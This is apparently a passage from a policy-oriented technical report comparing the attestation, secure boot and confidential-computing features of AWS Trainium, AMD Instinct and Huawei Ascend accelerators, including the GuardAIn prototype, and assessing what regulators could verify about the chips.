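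Suppose an AI company wants a customer to run its model on Trainium in the customer's own AWS account, without letting the customer copy the weights. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* gives the outline of the process:

1. The AI company builds an attestable machine image, the file from which an instance starts. It leaves out remote login and anything else that would let a person in. The build tool also produces reference measurements of the image.
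2. The company encrypts the weights and puts the key under the control of AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). It sets a policy that KMS may use the key only for an instance with matching measurements.
3. The customer launches the instance. NitroTPM, a virtual TPM that the Nitro System attaches to the instance, measures the software as it starts.
4. The instance asks for an attestation document and supplies a public key to go in it. The Nitro Hypervisor signs the document.
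5. KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with the policy. If they match, KMS encrypts its answer with the public key from the document, so only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
6. The instance decrypts the weights and loads them onto the Trainium chips.

One hash can cover the entire image because the hashes are nested. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a Linux tool hashes the read-only file system and puts the result in the kernel command line. NitroTPM hashes the single file that contains both the kernel and this command line. Changing a program on the disk therefore either changes the final hash or makes the system fail its own check.

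The AI company can check the document with its own key server instead of relying on KMS, and a regulator could do the same. AWS signs the document, so the tenant cannot forge it. This makes it more useful for governance than anything Google offers outsiders for TPUs, because a company that rents suitable Trainium instances could prove to a regulator which image it started, using existing hardware. The company would have to agree to this, or AWS would have to make it a condition of service. For Amazon's own workloads, such as its Ergo language model, Amazon would be vouching for itself.

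The attested image also doesn't determine everything the machine later runs. In one of the *AWS re:Invent 2025* talks that Kazuya transcribed by machine, the AWS engineer Alex Graf advises customers with secret code to treat it as data, by encrypting it and loading it after attestation. An outsider who sees only the attestation document would learn that a known loader started, but nothing about the code or model it then fetched. The image itself would have to restrict or report what it loads. An instance can request a document while it runs, as AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* explains, but the boot measurements in it would still describe the start-up.

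A policy tied to one exact image hash has to be changed whenever the image changes. AWS therefore lets customers accept any image signed under a particular certificate. Old images signed under that certificate also pass, so customers who want to prevent rollbacks have to issue a new certificate and change the policy themselves.

### Which instances qualify, and what the document measures

Attestation needs NitroTPM, and AWS does not offer it on every Trainium instance. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists Trn2 and Trn2u, the instance families with Trainium2 chips. The specifications for the China regions give more detail by size:

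| Instance type | NitroTPM | Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Trn1 and Trn1n, all sizes | No | No |
| trn2.3xlarge (one chip) | No | Yes |
| trn2.48xlarge (16 chips) | Yes | Yes |
| trn2u.48xlarge | Yes | Yes |
| Trn3 | Not listed | Not listed |

The requirements page lists no exception for the one-chip size, so its status outside China is a little uncertain. Trn3, which uses Trainium3 chips, has been on sale since December 2025 but is not on the NitroTPM list. The list is fairly current, since it includes machines with Graviton5, Amazon's newest server processor. Trn3's absence may well mean that it does not support attestation yet, though AWS does not say so.

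According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the attestation document holds a series of registers, each containing a hash of some part of the start-up process. The registers cover the virtual machine's firmware, the boot program and its settings, the secure-boot policy and the operating system. AWS does not describe any of them as covering an accelerator's firmware or identifying an individual chip.

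AWS's presenters have made the attestation sound broader. According to a transcript that Kazuya published as *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the AWS product manager William Yap said that NitroTPM measures everything about the instance and that the AI chip is within the instance's "protected boundary". But a chip can be inside that boundary because the hypervisor assigns it to only one virtual machine, even if the measurements don't include the chip's firmware.

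The measured virtual machine image includes Trainium's driver, the software the operating system uses to control the chip. If the driver also loads firmware from the image onto the chip, the hash covers that firmware indirectly, but AWS does not say whether the driver does this.

AWS fixes two of the registers for its own early boot code at constant values so that it can update the code without breaking customers' policies. These two registers therefore don't show whether the code has changed, and no register gives the hypervisor's version. A customer who compares attestation documents from two dates can tell whether the image has changed, but not whether AWS has changed the software beneath it. The signature shows that the machine is a Nitro machine, but the customer has to trust AWS about that underlying software.

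### Nitro Enclaves have no accelerator

AWS had a form of attestation before 2025. Nitro Enclaves, launched in 2020, let a customer set aside some of an instance's CPU and memory as a separate virtual machine. The enclave has no permanent storage or administrator, and it communicates only with its parent instance, over a local channel. It can get its own signed attestation document.

Enclaves suit small jobs such as signing a payment or handling a decryption key, but they cannot use an accelerator. A customer can create an enclave on a Trn2 instance, as the table shows, but the Trainium chips remain outside it. The enclave might protect a model's decryption key, but the decrypted weights must still go to the parent instance before Trainium can compute with them.

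Yap said in his talk that AI customers wanted the accelerators, networking and storage that enclaves lacked, and that an enclave with all of these would have looked much like an ordinary instance. AWS therefore brought attestation to ordinary instances. This is convenient for customers but gives them more work, because an enclave comes locked down, whereas they have to lock down an instance themselves when they build its image.

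### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has gone further than most cloud companies in checking its hypervisor. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small component inside the hypervisor that controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes what AWS has proved about it by formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified in every case, including cases that nobody thought to test:

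- No unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified command does what its specification requires.
- The code never hits a runtime error.
- The code makes no unsafe use of memory, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

A computer has checked the proofs, which run to 330,000 lines. They assume that the hardware and the compiler (the program that translates the source code for the processor) work correctly. So far they cover the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Saidi does not say whether they also cover assigning an accelerator to a virtual machine. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

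The engine is available on instances with Graviton5 processors. Trn1 and Trn2 have Intel hosts, so Saidi's announcement does not cover them. AWS now describes Graviton as the host processor for Trainium but does not give the generation, so a later Trainium server could run the engine. Wilson's slides mention isolation "across all AWS workloads", but Saidi's narrower statement is a more reliable description of what runs today. Even on a suitable host, the proofs would cover only the hypervisor, not the firmware on a Trainium chip.

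### The chips themselves

AWS's product description of Trainium assigns the security role to Nitro ("Nitro secures"). Public accounts of the chips are mostly about speed. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) gives Trainium3's arithmetic performance and its 144 GB of memory. AWS says it encrypts host memory, but it has made no comparable public claim about the accelerator's memory.

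The links between chips matter too, because a large model does not fit on a single chip. The smaller Trn3 system connects 64 chips across four servers through AWS's NeuronLink connections and a dedicated switch, and the larger system has up to 144 chips. Nitro Cards encrypt traffic on the ordinary network, but NeuronLink is a separate path that someone with access to the rack might try to tap.

AWSInsider (2024) reported AWS's principle that all externally accessible links between devices must be encrypted, and its plan to extend Nitro's encryption beyond CPUs to AI accelerators. The Trn2 specifications list encryption for remote disks, local disks and network traffic, but have no entry for NeuronLink or the link between host and accelerator. Encryption on those two links is therefore best treated as announced but not confirmed to be in place.

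AWS's re:Invent 2026 does not appear to have changed much about Trainium security. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* covers a new inference chip, higher performance targets for Trainium4 and new, faster Nitro Cards, but mentions no security feature on any Trainium chip. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* reports a new security check from the closing keynote, but it is for AI agents. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027, so AWS could still announce more before then.

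The new output chip, Trainium3SR, complicates attestation because an ordinary Trainium3 chip first processes the prompt, and Trainium3SR then generates the answer on the other side of AWS's network. A customer who wanted proof about the whole job would need evidence from the machines hosting both chips.

Amazon has not publicly documented secure boot or device attestation on Trainium2, Trainium3 or Trainium4. Trainium may have secure boot, since Amazon also designs the Nitro chips, which have a careful secure boot process, but this is a guess, and an outside party cannot base a governance scheme on it.

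### Trainium in a customer's building

AWS also installs its servers on customers' premises through a product called Outposts. The Nitro Controller in an Outposts machine uses an additional Nitro Security Key to help protect the encryption key for the drive that holds the server's firmware. But AWS does not support NitroTPM on Outposts, so instance attestation is unavailable in customers' buildings, where an outsider might most want it. A newer offering, AWS AI Factories, brings AWS's AI infrastructure into customers' data centres. The lack of NitroTPM support on Outposts does not establish whether attestation works in an AI Factory.

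Suppose a government ministry hosts Trainium servers in its own building and the Nitro design carries over unchanged. The ministry would control the doors, the power and the network cable, while AWS would control the firmware and start and stop instances through its control plane. The ministry's technicians would have no way to log in to the hypervisor or install a modified one. AWS could refuse to start new instances for the ministry, as Google could for whoever hosts a remotely run TPU. The AWS control plane would also have a record of the instances it had started.

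This would need no new feature on the chip, but a regulator would have to work through AWS, by law or by contract. A foreign ministry might not want to depend on an American company in this way.

The ministry could also unplug the network cable. New commands from AWS would then stop arriving, but AWS does not say in its description of Nitro how long a running instance would continue.

A more determined owner could remove the Trainium chips and try them in its own server, without Nitro. Whether they would start there depends on their own boot process, which AWS has not described. They would also have no documented way to attest their identity.

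## AMD Instinct and attestation by the accelerator itself

AMD sells its Instinct accelerators to cloud companies, server makers and research laboratories, which run them without AMD's involvement. Google and AWS can deny a tampered machine access to their networks, without which it is useless. AMD cannot do this to an Instinct GPU after the sale, and another company often builds the server around it. Evidence about the GPU therefore has to come from the GPU itself, or at least from the board it ships on.

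AMD advertises this kind of evidence for its MI350 and MI400 generations. It also claims that its newest chip, the MI455X, has a TEE on the GPU, which would bring it close to what Nvidia offers. But AMD has published much less than Nvidia about how these features work, and it tends to market protection of the CPU, the link and the GPU together as confidential AI.

### The security processor and the firmware it accepts

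An AMD GPU contains a small security processor, separate from the units that do the arithmetic. AMD's open-source Linux driver passes firmware for other parts of the GPU, such as the power controller, to this processor, which checks the signatures before loading anything. AMD's EPYC server CPUs also have a security processor, but it is on a different chip, so an attestation report from the CPU does not cover the GPU.

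In its May 2025 brief for the MI350X and MI355X, AMD names four security features:

- Device Secure Boot is there to ensure that only trusted firmware runs.
- Secure Update and Recovery has the same stated purpose. Going by the name, the GPU checks new firmware before installing it and can restore a working copy after a failed update.
- Platform-Level DICE Identity and Attestation verifies that the GPU is authentic.
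- Infinity Fabric Link Security protects traffic between GPUs on AMD's own high-speed link. AMD specifies encryption for this traffic, both in the brief and in its MI355X platform brochure.

A year later AMD (2026) listed the first three again for the MI350P, which puts the same architecture on an ordinary PCIe card. These are sales documents that give each feature a line or two, so they show what AMD claims to ship but not how well it works. Device attestation is best treated as undocumented for the older MI300 generation. The MI300 chips have a security processor that checks firmware, but this doesn't show that an outsider can verify anything about them.

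"Platform-level" could mean that each GPU holds its own identity key, or that one key on the shared circuit board covers all eight GPUs. The difference matters little on the MI350P, because the card carries a single GPU. On an eight-GPU board it matters to anyone tracking individual chips, since an owner could move a GPU to another board and leave a shared key behind. AMD uses "device-level" for the newer MI455X, which may be a real change or only a change of wording.

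AMD almost certainly signs the firmware itself, as Nvidia does, though AMD's briefs don't name the signer. The owner can still rewrite the driver and ROCm, AMD's software for running AI workloads, because both are open source. The owner could therefore remove a governance function from either, so AMD would have to put it in the signed firmware.

It is less clear whether the GPUs have rollback protection. The four features do not include it by name, although "Secure Update" could well cover it. Recovery makes this protection more important, because a GPU that can restore an earlier copy of its firmware needs a rule about which copies are too old. In its design for trusted devices, described below, AMD leaves part of this decision to the user, who can read the firmware version in the GPU's report and reject an old one. This lets a tenant refuse to send data to an outdated GPU, but it does not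 stop an owner from running outdated firmware for its own work.

It is also undocumented whether any Instinct GPU contains Caliptra. AMD helped found the project and, according to a CHIPS Alliance presentation, sits with Google, Microsoft and Nvidia on the committee that decides its major technical questions. The MI455X has "silicon root of trust" hardware and uses DICE, as a chip with Caliptra would. But AMD's own security processor could provide the same functions, and AMD does not name Caliptra in its technical white paper on the chip.

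### One attestation exchange

For the MI455X, AMD names SPDM as the protocol in its white paper on the CDNA 5 architecture. It has not set out the full exchange for the GPU, but the SPDM standard and AMD's earlier work on trusted devices fix most of the steps. Suppose an auditor wants to check an MI455X in somebody else's data centre:

1. The auditor generates a random number and sends it to the operator's server, which passes it to the GPU. The operator's software carries every message in the exchange but cannot forge the GPU's signature.
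2. The GPU returns its certificate chain. In AMD's example the chain starts with a root certificate belonging to the manufacturer, which vouches for a second manufacturer certificate, which vouches for the device's identity key. On a chip that uses DICE, there is usually a further certificate for a key derived from the firmware. The auditor starts from a root it already trusts and checks each signature down the chain.
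3. The GPU returns its measurements and signs them together with the auditor's random number. The auditor checks the signature and looks for its own number in the signed message.
4. The auditor compares the hashes with reference values for approved firmware. An unknown hash might mean tampering, or it might mean that AMD released an update last week and the auditor's list is out of date.

After attestation, the auditor knows that a genuine MI455X with known firmware responded, but not whether that GPU is in the server being checked, because the operator could have forwarded the request to another server.

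### Certificates, reference values and tools

In principle, anyone can verify the accelerator's attestation report, but they need AMD's root certificate, a current list of reference values and software that can interpret the report.

AMD provides much of this for its CPUs. It runs a public Key Distribution System that supplies the certificate for an EPYC chip's attestation key. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) proposes a standard format for the reference values that a verifier needs to check the CPU's attestation reports. Glaze works at Google, which rents out AMD-based confidential virtual machines.

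Nvidia does the equivalent for GPUs. Anyone can query its public service for signed reference values, which cover GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches, according to the IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*.

It is not publicly clear whether AMD offers an equivalent for Instinct. The hobby-scale verification tool described in doflink's *cgpu-attest* supports Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell GPUs and lists AMD as planned. This is weak evidence that AMD has no equivalent, and AMD may well give large customers what they need under a confidentiality agreement. In that case a big cloud company could verify its own Instinct GPUs, but a regulator would first have to ask AMD for help. If the keys are already on the chips, AMD could close this gap by publishing files, without changing the silicon.

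A scheme from the Open Compute Project lets verifiers rely less on the vendor. In the simple case, the vendor certifies the device's identity key before the device ships. Another organisation can issue its own certificate for the same key, and its verifiers can rely on that one instead. A cloud company might do this for every GPU it receives, and a regulator could do the same for GPUs at the border, as long as somebody powered them on and collected the keys. The identity key can change if the inputs that produce it change, and the old certificate then no longer applies, so a register of these certificates would need updating.

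Converge Digest's *AMD's Mark Papermaster History Shows That Open Ecosystems Win*, a summary of a talk by AMD's chief technology officer, reports that the MI400 generation would support "OCP attestation". It doesn't specify which of the Open Compute Project's documents AMD meant, so it isn't certain that the second certificate will be possible.

AMD also runs a Device Provenance Service, which is easy to confuse with attestation. AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* explains that a customer scans a barcode or enters a serial number and receives a signed record of how AMD made that device, including the factory, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. AMD mentions export violations among the problems that provenance addresses. The signature shows that AMD issued the record, but the exchange doesn't involve the chip, and anyone can copy a serial number onto another box. If the GPU's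 attestation certificate contained the same serial number, a verifier could connect the record to a live chip. AMD doesn't say whether the certificate contains that number, or whether the service's initial coverage of "AMD silicon components" includes Instinct.

### A protected CPU, a protected path and a protected GPU

Suppose a bank rents a server with an EPYC 9005 processor and an MI350P card, and wants to keep the cloud company's administrators from seeing customer records. Three protections are relevant.

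The first is a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which SEV-SNP provides. AMD has shipped SEV-SNP for years, and it doesn't depend on whose accelerator is in the server. For example, the early-access version of Nvidia's confidential containers, which ran on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, supported only AMD hosts with SEV-SNP.

The second is a protected path between the CPU and the GPU. Without it, SEV-SNP treats the GPU as though it belonged to the hypervisor, and the bank's records must pass through a bounce buffer that the hypervisor can read. Encrypting the records first helps only if the GPU can decrypt them.

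The third is a GPU that is itself a TEE. Once the records are in the GPU's memory, something has to stop the host's driver, which normally controls the GPU, from reading them. Encrypting the connection doesn't do this on its own, but TDISP also covers part of this because it requires a device to isolate each tenant's data from the host's software.

In its MI350P brief, AMD advertises that the card "combined with" EPYC 9005 CPUs secures data in use inside TEEs. The technical part of the brief attributes this to AMD SEV, a CPU technology, and AMD names neither TDISP nor a TEE on the card. On a literal reading, the bank gets SEV's protection but has no assurance of the other two. On its page about confidential AI, AMD more fairly calls extending protection from the CPU to accelerators a "key challenge".

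In some of its MI350 material, AMD also advertises SR-IOV, a standard way to divide one device among several virtual machines, as a means of isolating tenants. This protects tenants from each other but not from the operator, who controls the division.

### How SEV-TIO admits a device

SEV-TIO is the CPU's half of the protected path. AMD (2023) describes it in a white paper that comes with the warning that everything in it is a design goal, which actual products may not meet. The CPU's security processor acts as the go-between:

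1. The security processor opens an encrypted SPDM session with the device, and the two agree on keys for the PCIe link. The hypervisor carries these messages but cannot read them. From then on, a switch on the link or a person tapping it gets only encrypted traffic.
2. The hypervisor asks for the device to enter a "locked" state. Settings that affect security are now frozen, and the device cannot yet read or write memory.
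3. The virtual machine collects the device's certificates, its signed measurements and an "interface report". The last of these shows where the hypervisor has placed the device's control registers. Without it, a dishonest hypervisor could connect the virtual machine to some other device and pass it off as the GPU.
4. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the security processor records the permission in a table that the hypervisor cannot write. The device enters the "run" state and can use the virtual machine's private memory directly, with no bounce buffer.
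5. If anyone changes a frozen setting, the device moves to an error state. Before it serves another tenant it has to erase the previous tenant's data.

The virtual machine can check the certificates itself or pass them to a remote party that approves devices on its behalf. The tenant or the law could assign this role to an outside verifier. The verifier would then have power over what the virtual machine does with the GPU, but only while the virtual machine's software enforced its decisions.

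An owner can avoid this procedure, because a device in the unlocked state still works for virtual machines that cannot use TDISP or are configured not to. The hypervisor can also take a device back at any time without the virtual machine's approval. Both design choices make sense in a cloud, where old software has to keep running and operators have to recover stuck machines. However, a regulator cannot rely on SEV-TIO to make an owner submit a GPU for inspection, although a tenant can use it to refuse a suspicious one.

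AMD's encrypted PCIe link is meant to stop physical attackers, among others. But AMD put physical attacks on the CPU's memory out of scope for SEV-SNP in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). A tenant's data could therefore be safe on the PCIe link but exposed in the CPU's memory modules.

CPUs that support their half of the protocol are probably on the market. According to Converge Digest's summary, fifth-generation EPYC processors (the 9005 series) extend trusted I/O to accelerators. The GPU must also support its half of the protocol, and AMD does not claim this support in its MI350 briefs.

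### The MI455X and the Helios rack

The MI455X is the first Instinct GPU for which AMD clearly claims the third protection. It "supports a trusted execution environment (TEE) with Trusted I/O", according to the CDNA 5 white paper, and a virtual machine on it doesn't need to trust the host's operating system. When the virtual machine spans several GPUs, the protected area extends to all of them.

AMD designed the chip for Helios, a rack that holds 72 of the GPUs in 18 trays. Each tray has one sixth-generation EPYC CPU. In a July brief for the rack, AMD (2026) claims that each device has a DICE identity and can attest to it. The brief also lists "runtime attestation", "universal link encryption", "memory encryption" and a secure way to spread work over several GPUs. The operator can divide the rack into "virtual pods" of between 4 and 72 GPUs, so different tenants may share it.

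AMD gives 23 July 2026 as the GPU's launch date, and in early August xpu.pub (2026) expected it to reach customers later that quarter. AMD's product page lists volume deployments of Helios for the second half of 2026. The hardware should therefore be arriving about now. It is less certain that the software for confidential mode arrived with it, because AMD describes what the GPU supports but does not say whether customers can already use all of it.

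| Instinct product | Status | Secure boot and attestation | Encryption between GPUs | Protected path to CPU | GPU as a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300 series | Shipping | Firmware checks; attestation undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| MI350X, MI355X | Shipping | Claimed | Claimed | Not claimed in the briefs | Not claimed in the briefs |
| MI350P | On sale | Claimed | Claimed | Not claimed in the brief | Claimed only for the pairing with EPYC |
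| MI455X | Launched July 2026 | Claimed | Claimed, optional | Claimed as "Trusted I/O" | Claimed |

The MI430X, a version for scientific computing and government-backed AI, should follow in 2027. AMD's product page says nothing about its security features.

Several of the claims for Helios, including those about the link between the CPU and the GPU, need more detail before anyone could rely on them. TDISP and the encryption in the SEV-TIO paper were designed for PCIe, but the MI455X connects to its CPU over Infinity Fabric, which also lets the CPU read the GPU's memory directly. AMD may have used the same procedure for the new link or built its own. The phrase "universal link encryption" suggests that the link is encrypted either way. If the protocol is private, outside experts would have to rely on AMD's description because they couldn't check the device against a public standard, as they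 can with PCIe.

Traffic between GPUs is better documented. Each GPU contains a unit that can encrypt it with AES-256-GCM, which also detects tampering. AMD calls this encryption optional, so a careful tenant would want the attestation report to show whether it is on. All of this traffic passes through 12 switches, housed in trays that have their own processors and boot drives. AMD doesn't say whether the switches decrypt the traffic along the way. If they do, their firmware needs attestation too, but a tenant can ignore them if only the receiving GPU decrypts it.

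"Memory encryption" could refer to the GPU's own memory, which sits inside the chip package, or only to the EPYC host's memory. "Runtime attestation" presumably lets a verifier request an attestation from the GPU while it is working, which would be useful to a regulator interested in a long training run. It would be more useful if the GPU measured its firmware again for each request than if it returned the hashes recorded at start-up.

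Helios is a reference design that other companies build and sell under their own names. A rack could therefore contain GPUs and CPUs with AMD's certificates, a management module with the builder's certificates, and firmware settings chosen by the buyer. A tenant who wants privacy must check nearly all of these components and settings. A government that only wants to know whether an exported rack still holds its 72 GPUs could skip most of those checks and request a signed response from each GPU, provided AMD supplied the certificates and the owner kept the rack connected.

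## Huawei Ascend and the gap between prototype and product

AMD claims that its newest GPUs can attest for themselves but has published little about how. Huawei's researchers, by contrast, have described in detail how an Ascend accelerator could prove what it runs and shut out its host, and they built a prototype on a real chip. But Huawei's product documents mostly describe the security of Kunpeng, its server CPU, and it is much harder to establish which security features the Ascend chips have.

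Huawei calls Ascend chips NPUs, short for neural processing units, and sells them on cards and in servers under the name Atlas.

### Security features of the Kunpeng server

According to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, the Kunpeng CPU and Huawei's baseboard management chip each have a built-in root of trust, with keys stored in fuses to support secure boot and DICE. The CPU also contains a hardware security module, which Huawei says has defences against physical tampering and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. The first boot firmware, the security module and the management software have passed evaluations under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which outside laboratories examine a product.

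According to Huawei's *Secure Boot*, secure boot checks each software component in turn. Kunpeng servers can also do a measured boot and store the hashes in a TPM. The management software supports both the TPM and its Chinese counterpart, the TCM.

Kunpeng also offers confidential virtual machines through a design named virtCCA. This design reuses TrustZone, an older Arm feature that divides a processor into a "normal world" and a "secure world". *virtCCA* (2023) describes a monitor in the secure world that manages the protected virtual machines and produces attestation reports at their request. The host's hypervisor communicates with the monitor through a defined set of commands. Huawei also lists memory encryption based on a hardware root key.

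### How an accelerator joins a confidential virtual machine

Passthrough gives a virtual machine direct use of a physical device. In Kunpeng's confidential version, a controller in the CPU's PCIe hardware controls what can communicate with the device. Once the device is assigned to a confidential virtual machine, the host's software can no longer access the device. Huawei's *Device Passthrough (Physical Functions)* says the device needs no changes, because the CPU handles all the access control.

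AMD's SEV-TIO lets a virtual machine check a device before admitting it, but Huawei's *Enabling Device Passthrough* says that virtCCA passthrough "does not support device authentication". Huawei's Chinese-language *使能机密设备直通* says this is not supported "for now", so Huawei may intend to add it.

A tenant therefore has reason to believe that the host's software cannot reach the device in the slot, but has no cryptographic proof of what that device is. An operator could install an accelerator that has altered firmware, and the virtual machine's attestation report would probably look the same. As Huawei describes it, the protection also restricts access but does not encrypt the link, so someone who tapped the PCIe wires might still be able to read the data.

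Ascend support arrived gradually. In an earlier release, Huawei's *Enabling Confidential Device Passthrough* named two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the L20, as verified devices and no Ascend chip. Release 25.3.0 then added passthrough to a single 310P, an Ascend chip for inference, according to Huawei's *Change Description*. Huawei's *Feature Updates* for release 26.0.RC1 adds "Ascend single-card inference tasks" in confidential containers. (A container packages a program with everything it needs to run.)

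Huawei documents confidential computing with an Ascend accelerator, but only for one inference card at a time. This is not evidence that the 310P has a root of trust, because Huawei documents the same method for the MX C500, another company's accelerator. Huawei's *V1.0 Documentation* also lists a separate "CCA Kit" for confidential virtual machines in release 26.1.RC1, and the limit on device authentication may not apply to it.

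### What is established about Ascend itself

Huawei's Ascend manuals also cover passthrough, but of the ordinary kind. According to *NPU直通虚拟机* ("NPU passthrough to virtual machines"), the administrator of a training server such as the Atlas 800T A2 logs in to the baseboard management controller, powers the server down and checks which NPUs are enabled. The virtual machine then gets direct use of the NPU, but the manual does not claim that the administrator is shut out.

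The operator also installs firmware updates. *Upgrading Ascend 910 NPU Firmware*, from the German cloud company T-Systems, describes how the server's most privileged user uploads and runs a firmware package. The NPU may well check a signature before accepting the new firmware, but being able to run the installer doesn't show whether it does.

| Feature | Kunpeng, in product documents | Ascend, in product documents | Ascend 910A, in Huawei's research |
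|---|---|---|---|
| Root key in fuses | Yes | Not established | Yes |
| Secure boot | Yes | Not established | Yes |
| DICE | Yes | Not established | Not named, though keys derive from a fused root key |
| Attestation | Of the confidential virtual machine | Not established | Of firmware and of the tasks to run |
| Isolation from the host | Yes | One 310P card, isolated by the Kunpeng CPU | Yes, by modified Ascend firmware |

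It is also unclear whether the newer Ascend 950 series has any of these features. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes an Ascend roadmap that runs into 2028 and a link called UnifiedBus that is designed to connect more than 10,000 NPUs. Traffic between NPUs on such a link would not pass through Kunpeng's PCIe controller, so Huawei could not protect a large Ascend cluster just by extending today's single-card passthrough.

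### GuardAIn: the accelerator alone is trusted

The research in the table's last column comes from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and the university ETH Zurich. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) presented a first version that handled only inference, on an Atlas 300T card. *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, added training.

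GuardAIn's trust assumptions are nearly the opposite of virtCCA's. The CPU, operating system, hypervisor and NPU driver may all be hostile, and only the NPU is trusted. Two other parties use the machine, a model provider and a data provider, and they don't trust the cloud company or each other. A session goes as follows:

1. The NPU's security module derives temporary keys from a root key in its fuses. The NPU then agrees one secret key with the model provider (K_M) and another with the data provider (K_D), using Diffie-Hellman exchanges. It also sends them a signed measurement of its firmware.
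2. The model provider encrypts the model's weights and its operators, the small programs that each do one step of the computation. The data provider encrypts the input. The host copies everything to the NPU, and can see the model's layer structure but not its contents.
3. The host gives the command to run the model. The NPU's task scheduler first removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the data and the working space. Decryption cannot start until the NPU's memory manager confirms this.
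4. The NPU checks that the list of tasks is the one the providers agreed to.
5. General-purpose processor cores inside the NPU decrypt the model and data, and the NPU runs the model.
6. The NPU encrypts the result with K_D, wipes the input and lets the host collect the result. The decrypted model stays locked until the session ends.

Dhar and colleagues use "measured boot" for a process that also includes secure boot, meaning it refuses firmware without the manufacturer's signature. The process does not firmly prevent rollback, because an operator could install an older signed version. The two providers would have to notice this in the measurement and refuse to continue.

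### Checking the list of tasks

Step 4 is needed because the host's software still writes the task list, and a hostile host could add a task that copies part of the model into the output. GuardAIn prevents this with message authentication codes (MACs), short tags that only someone with the right key can compute.

For a model with three operators B₁, B₂ and B₃, the model provider computes a tag for each operator and then a tag for the sequence:

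bᵢ = MAC(K_M, Bᵢ)

S = MAC(K_M, b₁ ‖ b₂ ‖ b₃)

where ‖ means joining end to end. The model provider sends S to the data provider. The host chooses where each operator will sit in the NPU's memory and reports those addresses, PC, to the data provider as well. The data provider approves both with its own key:

P₁ = MAC(K_D, PC)

P₂ = MAC(K_D, S)

The NPU has both keys. It recomputes P₁ from the addresses in the actual task list and stops if the values differ. Then it decrypts the operators, rebuilds S from them and checks the result against P₂. A host that adds, removes or reorders a task changes at least one of these values.

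The attestation is for the two providers, and an outsider without either key learns nothing from it. A company that trains its own model on its own data would be both providers and would approve its own task list. Like Nvidia's confidential mode, GuardAIn blocks profiling of a running job.

### The prototype and its overheads

Dhar and colleagues built GuardAIn on an Ascend 910A without changing the hardware. They added about 2,000 lines of code to the firmware, driver and other Ascend software. PyTorch users can keep their existing code.

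| Test | Added time |
|---|---|
| Loading GPT-Neo (125 million parameters) | 50% to 71%, or about 0.17 seconds |
| Inference with GPT-Neo, 50-token input | 16.03% |
| Inference with GPT-Neo, 2,000-token input | 0.91% |
| Inference with Llama 2, Llama 3 and CodeLlama variants (7 to 13 billion parameters) | Generally under 0.1% |
| Training nanoGPT (162 million parameters) | 0.16% |
| Training ResNet-152, an image model, in batches of 256 | About 0.0003% |

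The overhead shrinks for larger models and longer inputs because encryption work grows in proportion to input length, while the model's computation grows faster. Loading adds overhead only once.

These numbers are very good, but they come from one NPU with 32 GB of memory running models that were small even at the time. Large models have to be split across many chips, and the traffic between them would need to be encrypted. Dhar and colleagues say that this needs dedicated encryption hardware. The prototype's encryption would be too slow, since it peaks at 6.1 gigabytes per second, about a tenth of the 60 gigabytes (480 gigabits) per second that the link between 910A chips carries.

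This limit matters less for governance, because a regulator who wants to know which firmware a chip runs needs only a short signed message from each chip. If a 910A can produce such a message, it can probably do so in a cluster of any size.

The experiments are weaker evidence about that message, because Dhar and colleagues describe implementing the encryption, memory lock and task checks but not building or testing the signed firmware report. In their tests, a simulated model provider used a secret it had already negotiated with the NPU. They call their security analysis informal, and it excludes side channels. Huawei will not release the code, which the conference's reviewers accepted as a trade-off for getting papers from industry.

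### What the research implies about Ascend hardware

Most of the authors worked at Huawei and had help from colleagues who knew the Ascend driver and task scheduler, so their description of the 910A deserves some weight. They describe a chip with a root key in its fuses, a security module, and a control processor that runs the NPU's firmware and can intercept commands from the host. They mention measured boot when describing the unmodified chip. They first mention the security module alongside their trust assumptions, so the evidence for it is a little weaker.

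In the method that Dhar and colleagues describe, the vendor programs the root key into the NPU during manufacture, whereas Google's Titan chips generate their own. The vendor could therefore, in principle, keep copies of the keys and use them to impersonate the chips.

Dhar and colleagues also assume that the cloud company supplies the public-key infrastructure that lets a verifier confirm a key belongs to a real Ascend chip. This is an odd choice because the design otherwise treats the cloud company as hostile, and whoever issues certificates could certify a fake NPU. Certificates from Huawei would be the natural fix, but the design does not include them.

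No documentation shows whether any part of GuardAIn has reached a product. The confidential-computing features that Huawei has since released for Ascend depend on a trusted Kunpeng CPU, a dependence GuardAIn was meant to remove.

### Firmware that only Huawei can sign

If the 910A is as Dhar and colleagues describe it, its hardware could host a simple governance function. The task scheduler handles every task, so new firmware could count them, and the security module could sign the count. This might take about as much code as GuardAIn, which has 2,000 lines. But the chip runs only firmware that Huawei has signed, so nobody can add the function without Huawei's cooperation.

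A German regulator that wanted usage reports from Ascend servers in Germany would need Huawei to write and sign the firmware, certify each chip's key, publish the expected hashes and keep all of this up to date. German law applies to the data centre but not to a signing key in China, and the Chinese government could forbid Huawei to help. Taking a chip apart would not give the regulator the signing key, because a chip normally contains only the public key used to verify firmware.

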